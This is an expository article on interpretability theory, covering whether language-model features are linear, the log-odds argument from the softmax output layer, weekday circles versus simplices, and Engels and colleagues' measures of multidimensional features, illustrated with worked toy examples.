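# Circular, multidimensional and magnitude-coded features, and what the output layer can explain about linear features

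## What does the log-odds argument for linear features say?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. The network turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out how those numbers encode features, which are things a person would recognise, such as a noun being plural or the day under discussion being a Tuesday. Their usual working assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, is that each feature is a straight line through the space of possible lists, so that moving along the line changes the feature and little else. Lee, Canby and colleagues counted 447 new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2025, up from 11 in 2023 (*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, 2026).

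The log-odds argument is one explanation of why features should be linear. The last step of the network is a linear map from activations to log-odds, so training ought to push concepts into a form that a linear map can extract. Some features do not seem to fit this argument. Weekdays lie on circles in several language models, and small recurrent networks can store a sequence using the magnitudes of vectors. Whether these cases contradict the argument depends on exactly what it assumes.

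### From text to probabilities

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer reads from a running vector and adds its output to that vector. This running vector is called the residual stream, and each token has its own, as Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. Attention layers bring in information from the streams of earlier tokens. Other layers process each token's stream separately and include a non-linear step.

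The model's last layer is the unembedding, which has a vector for each token in the vocabulary, with as many entries as the final activation. A token's logit, or raw score, is the dot product of its unembedding vector and the final activation (the sum of the products of matching entries). The softmax function then exponentiates every logit and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities that sum to one. Many models rescale the activation just before the unembedding, and "final activation" here means the vector after any such rescaling.

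Researchers mostly use two tools to find features. A linear probe is a linear function trained to read a concept from activations. An intervention changes an activation during a run to see how the output changes; steering is an intervention that moves the activation along a chosen path. A successful probe shows that the information is present in linear form but, as Lee and colleagues stress, it cannot establish that the model uses it. Probe results also depend on how the experimenter defines the concept. Nanda and colleagues probed a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Their probes reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy in telling black stones from white, but 99 per cent in telling "my stone" from "your stone".

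### Two claims under one name

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, split the hypothesis into two claims. First, every feature lies along a one-dimensional line. Second, an activation is a sum of such features, of which only a few are active at any time. In symbols,

activation = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

where each v is a fixed direction and each f is a number, the strength of that feature for the current text. The directions are nearly perpendicular to one another, and there are many more of them than the activation has dimensions. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a barer version of the second claim: the activation is the sum of one vector per concept.

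The claim that a concept has one direction is separable from the claim that the whole activation breaks up into a sparse sum. Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), conceded that his team's earlier definition of "linear" had conflated them. He now wanted the word to mean that features combine by addition and that a stronger feature is a longer vector. A feature that needs a plane can satisfy both conditions, so a counterexample to the first claim may not refute the second. The log-odds argument gives a reason for the first claim but doesn't address the second.

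Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the claim, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. One good counterexample refutes the strong version, but hardly anything could refute the weak one, because its defenders can always reply that the feature in question isn't one of the linear ones.

### The identity

Write f(x) for the final activation after a text x, and g(y) for the unembedding vector of a token y. The softmax gives

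p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the exponentials over the whole vocabulary. Take two tokens, y and y′, and divide one probability by the other. Z(x) is the same for both and cancels. Taking the logarithm leaves

log [p(y|x) / p(y′|x)] = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y′)).

The left side is the log-odds of y against y′. The right side is linear in the final activation.

For example, suppose a model has two-dimensional activations and a vocabulary of four tokens. Given the text "The ruler of a kingdom is a", suppose its final activation is (1.5, 0.5).

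| Token | Unembedding vector | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (2, 1) | 3.5 | 0.723 |
| queen | (2, −1) | 2.5 | 0.266 |
| man | (−1, 1) | −1.0 | 0.008 |
| woman | (−1, −1) | −2.0 | 0.003 |

The difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" is (0, 2). Its dot product with the activation is 1.0, so "king" is e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely as "queen". The difference between "man" and "woman" is also (0, 2), so the ratio is the same. Adding (0, −1) to the activation changes it to (1.5, −0.5). Both log-odds become −1.0, which makes the female word 2.7 times as likely in each pair, while the log-odds of "king" against "man" stay at 4.5. In this toy vocabulary gender has a single direction, which can be used both to detect gender with a probe and to change it with an intervention.

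But that result came from the choice of vectors, not from the identity. If "queen" is moved to (3, −1) and the other vectors stay the same, the king–queen difference becomes (−1, 2), and the original activation gives log-odds of −0.5 for "king" over "queen". The same activation now favours "queen" over "king" but still favours "man" over "woman". The identity still holds exactly for each pair, as it would in an untrained network or for unrelated tokens such as "king" and "carburettor". It makes the log-odds of each token pair linear in the activation, but a concept such as gender spans many pairs. A concept direction requires the differences for all those pairs to be parallel, which takes a further assumption about the data or about training.

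Even when word differences are parallel, reading a concept and changing it can require different vectors. In the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Victor Veitch points out that researchers have used "linear" for parallel word differences, for concepts that a logistic probe can predict, and for steering vectors, and that there is no obvious reason why these should coincide. If we move "man" to (−1, 0) and "woman" to (−1, −2) in the table, both gender differences are still (0, 2), so that remains the right vector for reading gender. But to change gender while keeping the odds of "king" against "man" constant, the push must now be perpendicular to (3, 1), for example (1, −3). *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives the general reason, which is that probe vectors and steering vectors transform differently under a change of coordinates,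 so identifying one with the other requires an extra choice of how to measure angles. The output probabilities don't determine that choice, because one can stretch or shear all the unembedding vectors and undo the change in the activations without altering any probability. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) also relies on this freedom. Such a change keeps parallel vectors parallel but may not preserve right angles.

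### Constant odds and parallel differences

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, supplied the missing assumptions. Their model of language contains a list of binary concepts, each with the value 0 or 1. A token corresponds to one full assignment of values, so "king" and "queen" might agree on everything except gender. A context fixes some concepts and leaves the others open. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty and leaves gender open. The probability of the next token then depends on the context only through the concepts that the context fixes. (The paper's term for f(x) is the embedding of the context; it is the final activation in the vocabulary used here.)

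Their Theorem 3 assumes that, for a given concept, the model's log-odds between two tokens that differ only in that concept are the same for every such pair and in every context that leaves the concept open. This constant must equal the log-odds of the concept's two values in the population as a whole. If so, the difference vectors for all such pairs are parallel after projection onto the space that the open contexts span.

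The proof is short, and the toy example carries it. Suppose two contexts leave gender open, with final activations (1.5, 0.5) and (−1, 0.5), and suppose the constant is 1.0. Let (a, b) be the difference vector of some male–female pair. The identity turns the condition into two equations:

1.5a + 0.5b = 1

−a + 0.5b = 1

The only solution is a = 0, b = 2. Every male–female pair must satisfy the same two equations, so every pair has the difference (0, 2). With more dimensions and contexts, there are more equations of the same kind. The proof shows that the projected differences are identical, not just parallel.

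The projection is needed because, in a context that fixes gender, the wrong word has probability zero in this model, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Jiang and colleagues therefore exclude those contexts, along with whatever part of the difference vectors only those contexts could detect. Along the part that remains, all open contexts give the same value, the base rate of the concept, so Theorem 3 does not apply to the part of the vector that distinguishes a male context from a female one. If the two values are equally common, the constant is zero, the equations above give a = b = 0, and the "parallel" vectors are all the zero vector. The condition also covers pairs that the context has ruled out on other grounds, such as "man" and "woman" after "The ruler of a kingdom is a", where there is no ratio to learn from the data.

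Constant odds hold when concepts are independent of one another, but real concepts often are not. For example, the odds of male against female differ between texts about monarchs and texts about nurses. For this case, Jiang and colleagues prove a weaker result in an appendix (Theorem 10). They let each concept depend directly on a set of neighbouring concepts, and they require the correct log-odds only in contexts that fix all the neighbours. The projected differences then lie in a subspace (a flat region spanned by one or more directions) of at most 2ᵏ dimensions, where k is the number of neighbours. This gives one dimension with no neighbours, as before, and up to four with two. So even for binary concepts at the final layer, the log-odds argument by itself guarantees a subspace, which reduces to a single direction when the concepts are independent.

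### What gradient descent adds

Theorem 4 instead uses exactly the contexts that Theorem 3 excludes. It considers only two contexts, one that fixes gender as male and leaves everything else open, and one that does the same for female. In the first, "queen" should have probability zero against "king", so the log-odds of "king" against "queen" should be infinite. In the second, they should be minus infinity. No finite vector achieves this, so gradient descent, which adjusts the vectors step by step to reduce the error, keeps lengthening the difference vector for as long as training runs.

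As the difference vector grows without limit, its direction converges. The task is equivalent to binary classification, and earlier work had shown that gradient descent on such a task approaches the direction of the maximum-margin separator, which keeps the two classes as far apart as possible for a vector of a given length. If the two contexts have final activations (1, 1) for male and (1, −1) for female, that direction is (0, 1). The pairs "man" and "woman" and "king" and "queen" are both trained on these two activations, so their differences turn towards (0, 1) whatever vectors they start from. The cosine between the two differences (1 for parallel vectors, 0 for perpendicular ones) therefore tends to 1.

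Theorem 4 trains only the unembedding vectors and holds the activations fixed, while Theorem 5 trains both. In that second case, if all the vectors start mutually perpendicular, with equal lengths within each group, the difference between the two context activations also lines up with the word differences. That would explain why one direction can be used both to read a concept and to steer it.

These theorems don't require constant odds, so they are the stronger half of the case. But they describe a much smaller problem than language modelling. The loss function covers one concept and two contexts, and the authors present it only as a subproblem that shows a tendency of training. Their three-concept example shows how this tendency can fall short. If a model learns only the contexts for the first two concepts, its difference vectors for the second concept can be parallel within each group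 of tokens that share the first concept's value, but not across the two groups. Separating the two concepts requires a richer set of contexts.

### The simulations and the LLaMA-2 checks

Jiang and colleagues then tested whether the effect extends beyond the theorems. They generated random networks of three to seven binary concepts, sampled values from them, hid some at random and trained a model to predict the hidden values. The concepts in these networks can depend on one another, so the setup does not guarantee constant odds. The average cosine between unembedding differences for the same concept was still 0.972 with three concepts and 0.995 with seven. Between unembedding differences and activation differences, it was 0.980 and 0.981. Training with a different optimiser, Adam, gave somewhat lower figures, with average cosines between unembedding differences ranging from 0.910 to 0.996.

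The most important variation of the simulation left out some combinations of concepts, because real vocabularies do not have a word for every combination. With twelve concepts, the average cosine was still 0.896 for unembedding differences but fell to 0.551 for activation differences. The paper suggests too little training, or the extra zero probabilities, as the cause. The drop matters to interpretability researchers because they mostly look for features in activations. The simulated model also had no layers. Its f and g were lookup tables with one free vector for each context and each token, which suits a theory of the output step but does not model the interior of a network.

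Jiang and colleagues checked the theory on a real model, the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. They took sentences in two languages, averaged the differences between their activations, and compared the result with word-pair differences for 27 concepts. The French–Spanish activation difference aligned better with the French–Spanish word difference and with related language pairs than with unrelated concepts. They also used Winograd sentences, which come in pairs that differ in a word or two ("because it is too wide", "because it is too narrow"). The average cosine between an activation difference and its matching word difference was 0.042, against 0.011 for non-matching ones. The gap is in the expected direction but small. Two random vectors in the model's 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value. Word differences for unrelated concepts were nearly perpendicular,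 as the theory predicts, but so are random vectors. Jiang and colleagues read the partial alignment as strong support, though they allow that abstract concepts need not lie in a one-dimensional space, in which case a cosine between two single vectors is the wrong measure.

### Four premises

The argument of Theorem 3 needs four conditions to get from the identity to one direction per concept. Theorem 4 replaces the second condition with assumptions about training and keeps the other three.

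1. **The concept has two values.** Male and female fit; seven weekdays do not, at least not as they stand. Binary variables are a modelling choice in Jiang and colleagues' paper. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) criticises earlier theory for this restriction, along with its reliance on pairs of single tokens.

2. **Its log-odds are the same in every context that leaves it open.** This is the premise about which Jiang and colleagues are frankest. They call log-odds matching potentially "restrictive", and "stringent" when it has to hold under every possible conditioning. Theorem 10 shows the price of relaxing it, which is a subspace in place of a line.

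3. **The concept can be read off the next token.** In the model each token reveals the value of every concept. Jiang and colleagues assume this for simplicity and acknowledge that it may fail in real language models. It can hardly hold in full: fifteen binary concepts have 32,768 combinations, and LLaMA-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. A narrower version, in which the next token reveals the one concept under study, is plausible for "king" and "queen". It fails whenever the next token is "the" and the concept matters only later in the sentence.

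4. **The activation is the one that the output matrix multiplies.** The theorems are about f and g, the final activation and the unembedding vectors, and by themselves they have no bearing on earlier layers. Between an earlier activation and the output stand further layers with non-linear steps, and these can compute a linear final feature from a non-linear earlier one. Suppose an earlier layer holds a number a, and later layers turn it into |a| − 1, which becomes the log-odds of female against male. At the output the concept is perfectly linear. At the earlier layer both a = 2 and a = −2 mean female while a = 0 means male, and no linear probe on a can separate them. Lee and colleagues object for this reason to citing the theorems in support of linear features at intermediate layers, which is where experiments tend to find the clearest ones. Nor does a direction from the final layer carry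 over to an earlier one just because the two vectors have the same length: Yao and colleagues require an explicit map between the layers first.

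## What does the argument predict for a concept with more than two values?

Suppose the text so far is "The meeting is on" and the next token is one of the seven days of the week. The concept has seven values, so the first of the four premises fails. The softmax is unchanged, and the log-odds between any two days are still linear in the final activation, but one number no longer determines all the log-odds.

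### Six numbers for seven days

The seven days of the week form 21 pairs, each with its own log-odds, but most of these are redundant. For example, the log-odds of Monday against Wednesday equal those of Monday against Tuesday plus those of Tuesday against Wednesday. If we know the log-odds of Monday against each of the other six days, we can calculate the other 15. In general, a concept with K values has at most K − 1 independent log-odds.

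How many of the six actually come into play depends on the texts. To count them, draw up a table with a row for each context and a column for each day, and enter the logarithm of the probability of that day in that context. Then subtract from each row its own average. By the identity, the entry for context x and day k becomes

f(x)·(g(k) − ḡ)

where ḡ is the average of the seven days' unembedding vectors. The normalising term Z(x) has dropped out, as it did for two tokens.

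The rank of this centred table is the smallest number of patterns from which we can build every row by scaling and adding. It is also the number of dimensions that the vectors g(k) − ḡ span, ignoring any part of them that has zero dot product with every activation. So for a concept with many values, the log-odds argument predicts a subspace whose dimension is this rank. The rank is at most K − 1, because every row sums to zero.

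The rank can be six or lower, depending on how the contexts differ. If each context clearly indicates one day, with probability 0.94 for that day and 0.01 for each of the others, the rank is six. If contexts differ only in how strongly they favour the end of the week over the beginning, so that every log-odds is a fixed multiple of a single score, the rank is one and the concept has a single direction. In real data, small irregularities will nearly always raise the exact rank to six, so it is more useful to ask how many dimensions account for most of the variation.

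*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) used a table of this kind for the whole vocabulary, without the centring. If the activation has fewer dimensions than the table's rank minus one, no setting of the parameters can give the right probabilities in every context. That limit may matter for a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, but seven weekdays taken alone need at most six of the thousands of dimensions in a large model. Lack of room is therefore not an obvious reason for a model to put its weekdays in a plane.

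### Why one direction is not enough

If the table has rank one, the logit of day k is a_k·h plus a term that all seven days share, where a_k is a fixed number for the day and h depends on the context. The day with the largest a_k has the highest logit when h is positive, and the day with the smallest a_k does when h is negative. All seven days tie when h is zero, so the five days in between can never be the sole top prediction. For example, if the values run from −3 for Monday to 3 for Sunday in steps of one, Thursday's value is 0, and its probability is highest at h = 0, where it is one in seven.

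A bias, which is a fixed number added to a token's logit in every context, changes this. Each logit becomes a_k·h + b_k, a straight line as a function of h, and the top prediction is the token whose line is highest at a given h. With suitable biases, each day's line is highest over some range of h. If we set b_k to −a_k²/2 and multiply every logit by 10, the day whose a_k is nearest to h is always the top prediction, and at h = 0 Thursday has a probability of 0.987. The model doesn't need an explicit bias, since any part of the final activation that stays the same in all contexts adds a fixed amount to each logit.

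So activations that vary along only one line can produce all seven days. The centred table has rank two in this case because the biases form a second pattern alongside the a_k. The unembedding vectors (a_k, b_k) lie on a parabola. The days form a row with two ends, so to get from Sunday to Monday, h has to pass back through the other five days.

### Tokens that can never win

With two dimensions and no bias, any of the seven days can be the most probable if their unembedding vectors are the corners of a convex polygon. Each corner extends further than the others in some direction. An activation pointing in that direction has its largest dot product with that corner, and lengthening the activation brings that day's probability as close to one as we like. The logit for a vector inside the polygon is a weighted average of the corners' logits, so it cannot exceed the largest of them.

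Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020), in *Stolen Probability*, proved this bound for any number of dimensions. The convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the vectors, takes the place of the polygon. They also looked for the effect in small recurrent language models, using an approximate test that missed some of the words inside the hull. They compared the highest probability each word reached anywhere in the training text. In a model with 50-dimensional vectors, these peaks averaged 0.004 per cent for the top 500 words that the test placed inside the hull and 44.3 per cent for the top 500 other words. In a stronger model with 200-dimensional vectors, the averages were 40.0 and 97.3 per cent.

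Demeter and colleagues correctly argue that biases cannot remove the bound, because they shift it only by a constant factor, but that factor can be large. In the row of days above, Thursday's a_k lies between Wednesday's and Friday's, yet with the biases Thursday is 148 times as likely as either at h = 0.

Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, wrote an exact test for unpredictable tokens that accounts for biases. They found none in seven language models, including BERT and GPT-2. Of 143 translation models, 13 had some, nearly all of them rare or garbled fragments. They also report that a randomly drawn output layer with 10,000 tokens should have none once it has more than about 30 dimensions. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) applied the same code to two more models and again found none.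 These models are old, but current ones have far more than 30 dimensions, and weekday names are common words. The theorem is useful for understanding what a plane can do, but it probably doesn't limit weekday predictions in any large model in practice.

### The softmax on a circle

The most regular convex polygon with seven corners has them evenly spaced round a circle. Number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, and give day k the unembedding vector (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)). Let the activation have length r and angle θ. The dot product is r cos(θ − 2πk/7), so

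p(k) ∝ exp(r cos(θ − 2πk/7)).

If the activation points exactly at one day, the probabilities depend only on r:

| r | The day itself | Each day one step away | Each day two steps away | Each day three steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.956 | 0.022 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.764 | 0.116 | 0.002 | below 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.463 | 0.218 | 0.040 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.221 | 0.183 | 0.120 | 0.086 |
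| 0 | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.143 |

At a fixed angle, every log-odds is r times a constant, so shrinking r moves them all towards zero until the seven days are equally likely. In this idealised output, the angle determines which day is most likely and the radius determines how confident the prediction is. Experiments would have to test whether real models use the radius this way.

All 21 log-odds in this example are exactly linear in the activation, as the identity requires, but no single direction puts the days in order. Along the direction that points at Monday, Monday is at 1, Tuesday and Sunday are both at 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday are both at −0.22, and Thursday and Friday are both at −0.90. Along any other direction, the values also rise on one side of the circle and fall on the other. A circle of weekdays at the final layer is therefore a counterexample to the claim that every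 feature has one direction, even though it is compatible with the softmax identity that people cite to support that claim.

The circle does restrict what the model can output. Suppose the text is "The clinic opens only on Mondays and Thursdays, so your appointment will be on a". The model should give each of those days a probability of about 0.5 and the other days almost none. On the circle, Monday and Thursday have equal logits at only two angles. One is between Tuesday and Wednesday, which both get higher logits there than Monday and Thursday. The other is Saturday's own angle, where Saturday gets the highest logit. The model can output "Monday or Tuesday" easily, because those days are neighbours and the activation can point halfway between them.

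The same restriction limits how tokens can be ranked by probability. Grivas and colleagues show that four tokens in two dimensions, without a bias, can appear in only 12 of their 24 possible orders, while three dimensions allow all 24. Seven tokens, one for each day of the week, have 5,040 possible orders. In two dimensions, the two tokens in each of the 21 pairs are equally likely along a line through the origin, so the lines cut the plane into at most 42 sectors, each with its own order. When the tokens are evenly spaced on a circle, many of these lines coincide and only 14 orders remain. In all 14, the second most likely day is next to the most likely one on the circle.

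### Polytopes and simplices

In workshop slides on the geometry of concepts, Park and colleagues write that many-valued concepts pose a difficulty because "a linear direction can only encode a binary concept". The row of days shows that this claim needs a qualification about biases. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) addresses the difficulty by giving each value of the concept its own vector.

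A value such as "Monday" has no natural opposite, and the log-odds of Monday against the other six days combined are not linear in the activation. As the activation moves outward along Monday's angle on the circle, the log-odds rise from −1.79 at r = 0 to 1.17 at r = 5 and 3.07 at r = 10, so they rise less over the second five units than over the first. Park and colleagues instead define a feature such as "is an animal" by the effect of adding its vector to the activation. This should raise the probability of an animal word without changing the relative probabilities of different animals or of unrelated concepts. They show that, with a suitable choice of origin, such a vector has the same positive dot product with the unembedding vector of every animal word and a dot product of zero with that of every other word.

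They then represent a categorical concept, such as {mammal, bird, fish, reptile}, by the convex hull of its values' vectors. This hull is a polytope, the generalisation of a polygon to any number of dimensions. They proved in 2024 that if the model can produce every possible distribution over the K values, the K vectors form a simplex, which is a polytope with K corners in K − 1 dimensions, such as a triangle for three values or a tetrahedron for four. The condition means that all K − 1 log-odds can vary freely, so the centred table has the highest possible rank. The clinic sentence shows that the circle fails this condition.

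For values that exclude one another, the dot products imply a simplex. Monday's vector has a positive dot product with the unembedding vector of "Monday", while the vectors for the other six days, and any combination of them, have a dot product of zero with it. Monday's vector therefore cannot be a combination of the other six, and the same is true for each of the other days. But if the seven unembedding vectors lay exactly on a circle, the vectors that Park and colleagues define would not exist, because no vector in the plane has the same dot product with six corners of a heptagon and a different one with the seventh.

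To check the theory, Park and colleagues estimated vectors for 957 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings, in Google's Gemma model, and plotted animal categories as simplices. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reran their code on five nonsense categories of unrelated objects, which also formed simplices. The animal categories still formed simplices with a random, untrained unembedding matrix. This happens because a handful of random vectors in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions are almost certain to be independent, and independent vectors always form a simplex.

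In a reply, Park agreed that the original experiments had too few baselines and described new experiments. These test a different claim from the one about simplices, that the vector for a parent category such as "animal" should be perpendicular to the difference between the vector for a child category such as "mammal" and the parent's. He has a good answer on that claim, because when he estimated the parent and child vectors from separate words, the perpendicularity held in the real model but not in a version with shuffled vectors. He conceded more about simplices. He wrote that the contribution is defining vectors that have a magnitude, and that the polytopes follow from these vectors. The theory also predicts that the words of each category should sit at its corner, but he reported that in practice they are "slightly dispersed" around it.

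That last prediction is the one worth testing, since random categories would not satisfy it automatically. Finding a simplex is, by itself, very weak evidence. In their 2025 abstract, Park and colleagues claim polytopes and don't mention simplices. That claim is safer but less informative, because the convex hull of seven points on a circle is also a polytope (a heptagon).

### Hidden variables with many values

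*I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) also derives a subspace, but with a different argument. It assumes that hidden concepts generate both the context and the next token. Each concept can have any finite number of values, and the concepts can depend on one another in any way. The main theorem is that the final activation is approximately a fixed linear map of a list of log-probabilities given the context, one for each joint setting of the concepts. The theorem requires that the model has learned the true next-token probabilities and that unembedding differences span the activation space. The approximation is good only if the context and the next token together almost determine the concepts, and the concept probabilities don't change too sharply from one token to another.

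When two contexts differ in only one concept, such as the day of the week, a corollary gives the difference between their activations as a matrix times the change in the log-probabilities of that concept's values. The matrix has one column for each of the K values. Its columns sum to zero because it is built from differences between probability distributions, so it can produce at most K − 1 dimensions, which is one for a binary concept and six for the days of the week. The rank argument gives the same maximum. The corollary takes the limit in which each context completely determines the value of each concept, so the log-probabilities of the excluded values go to minus infinity, which is also a problem in the binary theory.

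Unlike the simplex theorem, this result doesn't require that every distribution over the days be possible, and it doesn't determine the shape the days form, which could be a simplex, a circle or a row. The experiments don't help to choose between these shapes, because Liu and colleagues have a theorem for concepts with more than two values but tested only binary ones. Their simulated variables have two values each, and their tests on real models such as LLaMA-2 and Pythia used 27 concepts defined by pairs.

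### Is the circle part of the simplex?

Training also gives a reason to expect a regular simplex. In networks trained to sort inputs into classes, the final-layer activations for each class tend to gather at one corner of a simplex, an effect called neural collapse. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) cites work that extends this result to language models by treating the next token as a "soft" label, a spread of probabilities over several right answers. This seems to conflict with a circle, since the days of the week would all be equally far apart in a regular simplex, while on a circle Monday is closer to Tuesday than to Thursday.

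The circle and the simplex are closely related. We can split the six dimensions of a seven-cornered simplex into three planes, with the days evenly spaced round a circle in each. In the first plane they follow calendar order. In the second, each day is two places further round than the day before, and in the third it is three places further round. If the three circles have equal radii, all the distances between days are equal and the simplex is regular. Projecting it onto the first plane gives a perfect circle in calendar order. But the days vary no more in this plane than in any other, and we could find an equally good circle with the days in alphabetical order.

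The calendar circle stands out only if the log-probabilities are higher for neighbouring days than for distant ones. Suppose there is one context for each day. In that context the day itself has a probability of 0.80, each day one step away has 0.08, each day two steps away has 0.015 and each day three steps away has 0.005. The centred table of log-probabilities has its full rank of six, so the days form a simplex. The simplex is far from regular, because the first plane holds 92 per cent of the table's variance, the second 5 per cent and the third 3 per cent. A plot of its two strongest dimensions would show a clean circle.

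The remaining 8 per cent still matters for the output. If we delete the second and third planes from the logits, the probability of the correct day falls from 0.80 to about 0.50. Enlarging the circle to r = 5.55 restores it to 0.80, but then a day two steps away has a probability of 0.0009 instead of 0.015. Variance in the table is therefore a poor measure of how much a dimension contributes to the probabilities, and the other dimensions can still affect them when a circle explains nearly all the variance.

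The clinic sentence is a better test, and adding the second plane to the first is enough to get it right. Those four dimensions let us give each day a logit of −10 times the product of two factors, 1 − cos(angle from Monday) and 1 − cos(angle from Thursday). The product is zero for Monday and Thursday and positive for every other day, and Monday and Thursday each get a probability of 0.495. The same method works for any pair of days. *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck* (Grivas, Vergari and Lopez, 2023) uses the idea in a related setting, where a classifier can attach several labels to one input. It builds the output layer from waves of increasing frequency, which guarantees that the classifier can predict every combination of up to a chosen number of labels. If a language model splits its probability evenly between Monday and Thursday and leaves little for the other days, it must be using more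 than the calendar circle at its final layer, even if a two-dimensional plot of its weekdays looks like a circle.

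## When does a feature need more than one dimension?

At the output layer, we can count a concept's dimensions from its table of log-odds. Activations at earlier layers have no such table, because several more layers separate them from the probabilities. Engels and colleagues wanted a test that worked there too, so their definition depends only on which points a feature occupies in activation space and how often.

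### Two ways to split a feature

They define a d-dimensional feature as a function f that maps some of the possible inputs to points in d-dimensional space. The feature is active only on those inputs. For example, a function that maps each whole-number token to its value is a one-dimensional feature that is active only on those tokens. Some inputs are more common than others, so the feature's values have a probability distribution, which we can picture as a cloud of points.

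A feature is reducible if we can rotate and shift the cloud so that its coordinates fall into two groups, a and b, that meet at least one of two conditions:

1. The feature is separable: p(a, b) = p(a)·p(b), so knowing a gives no information about b.
2. The feature is a mixture: p(a, b) = w·p(a)·δ(b) + (1 − w)·p₂(a, b), where w is strictly between 0 and 1 and δ(b) puts all its probability at b = 0. The two parts must not overlap. With probability w the point lies in a flatter space where b is zero, and otherwise it lies outside that space.

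If no rotation and shift meets either condition, the feature is irreducible.

The paper uses dog breeds as an example of a mixture. Suppose each breed has its own axis, with poodles at (1, 0, 0), beagles at (0, 1, 0) and terriers at (0, 0, 1). Let a be the first coordinate and b the other two. Then b is zero for poodles and non-zero for the other breeds, so "poodle" can be separated out as its own feature. The same step separates beagles from terriers. The three-dimensional feature therefore consists of three one-dimensional features that never occur together.

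Engels and colleagues give latitude and longitude as an example of a separable feature. They treat the two numbers as independent, and therefore as two features. The independence is only approximate, since no place in the mainland United States is both as far east as Maine and as far south as Florida. The feature is not a mixture, because every place has both a latitude and a longitude.

A circle with points spread evenly around it is irreducible because it fails both conditions. Its horizontal and vertical coordinates are not independent, since knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other, and rotating the circle doesn't change this. It is not a mixture either, because a straight line crosses the circle at no more than two points, and under a continuous distribution two points have probability zero.

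### Seven separate points

But weekdays are discrete. Suppose they lie at exactly seven points on a circle. We can draw a line through Monday's point that misses the other six, and let b be the distance from that line. Then b is zero with probability one in seven and non-zero otherwise, so the feature is a mixture. The same step works for every other day. Taken literally, the definition makes these seven points reducible to seven one-day features, just as the dog breeds are.

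With a little noise, the feature no longer counts as a mixture. If each point becomes a round blur, however small, no line holds a positive share of the probability. A definition this sensitive to noise cannot settle what a real network does, so in practice Engels and colleagues replace it with two scores that measure how reducible a feature is.

The first is the separability index,

S(f) = min I(a; b),

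where the minimum runs over all rotations and I is the mutual information, the number of bits that a reveals about b:

I(a; b) = Σ p(a, b) · log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a)·p(b))].

It is zero when the coordinates are independent. To calculate it for a cloud of points in a plane, they rescale the cloud and rotate it through 1,000 angles. At each angle, they sort the points into a 40-by-40 grid and apply the formula to the cell frequencies. They keep the lowest result.

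The second is the ε-mixture index,

M_ε(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε·√E[(v·f + c)²] ),

where the maximum runs over all vectors v and numbers c. In a plane, v·f + c = 0 is a straight line. The index is the largest share of the points that we can catch in a thin band around such a line, with a half-width of ε times the typical distance of the points from the line. Engels and colleagues set ε to 0.1 and look for the best band by gradient descent. Because gradient descent needs a smooth function, they start with a band that has blurred edges and sharpen them over 10,000 steps.

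An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index. The first row of the table follows from the geometry of a regular heptagon, and Engels and colleagues measured the values in the other rows.

| Points in a plane | ε-mixture index | Separability index (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven exact points, evenly spaced and equally common | 0.286 | 1.95 |
| Synthetic irreducible feature | 0.178 | 2.68 |
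| Synthetic mixture | 0.640 | 0.37 |
| Synthetic separable feature | 0.079 | 0.12 |
| Weekdays in GPT-2 | 0.475 | 0.95 |

By these scores, seven exact points on a circle are close to irreducible. No line passes through more than two corners of a heptagon, so the mixture index is 2/7, or about 0.29, compared with about 0.22 for a continuous circle. The seven-cornered simplex from the previous section would have an index of 0.86, because a flat face in its six dimensions passes through six of the seven corners. This difference is a better reason to treat the circle as a unit than the strict definition provides. Any direction that detects Monday on the circle also responds to Tuesday and Sunday, whereas on a simplex each day can have a direction that doesn't respond to the other six.

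Engels and colleagues calculate their scores only for two-dimensional projections. A regular simplex can project onto a perfect heptagon, so the scores cannot show whether the weekdays lie in a single plane.

### Searching with a sparse autoencoder

To find candidates without deciding in advance which concepts to look for, Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a long list, called a dictionary. It first multiplies the activation x by a matrix E and replaces every negative result with zero (the ReLU function). The remaining positive numbers are the strengths of the dictionary vectors, which are the columns of a second matrix D. Training minimises

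‖x − D·ReLU(E·x)‖² + λ·(number of non-zero strengths).

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many vectors at once. In practice, a smoother penalty replaces the count of vectors used.

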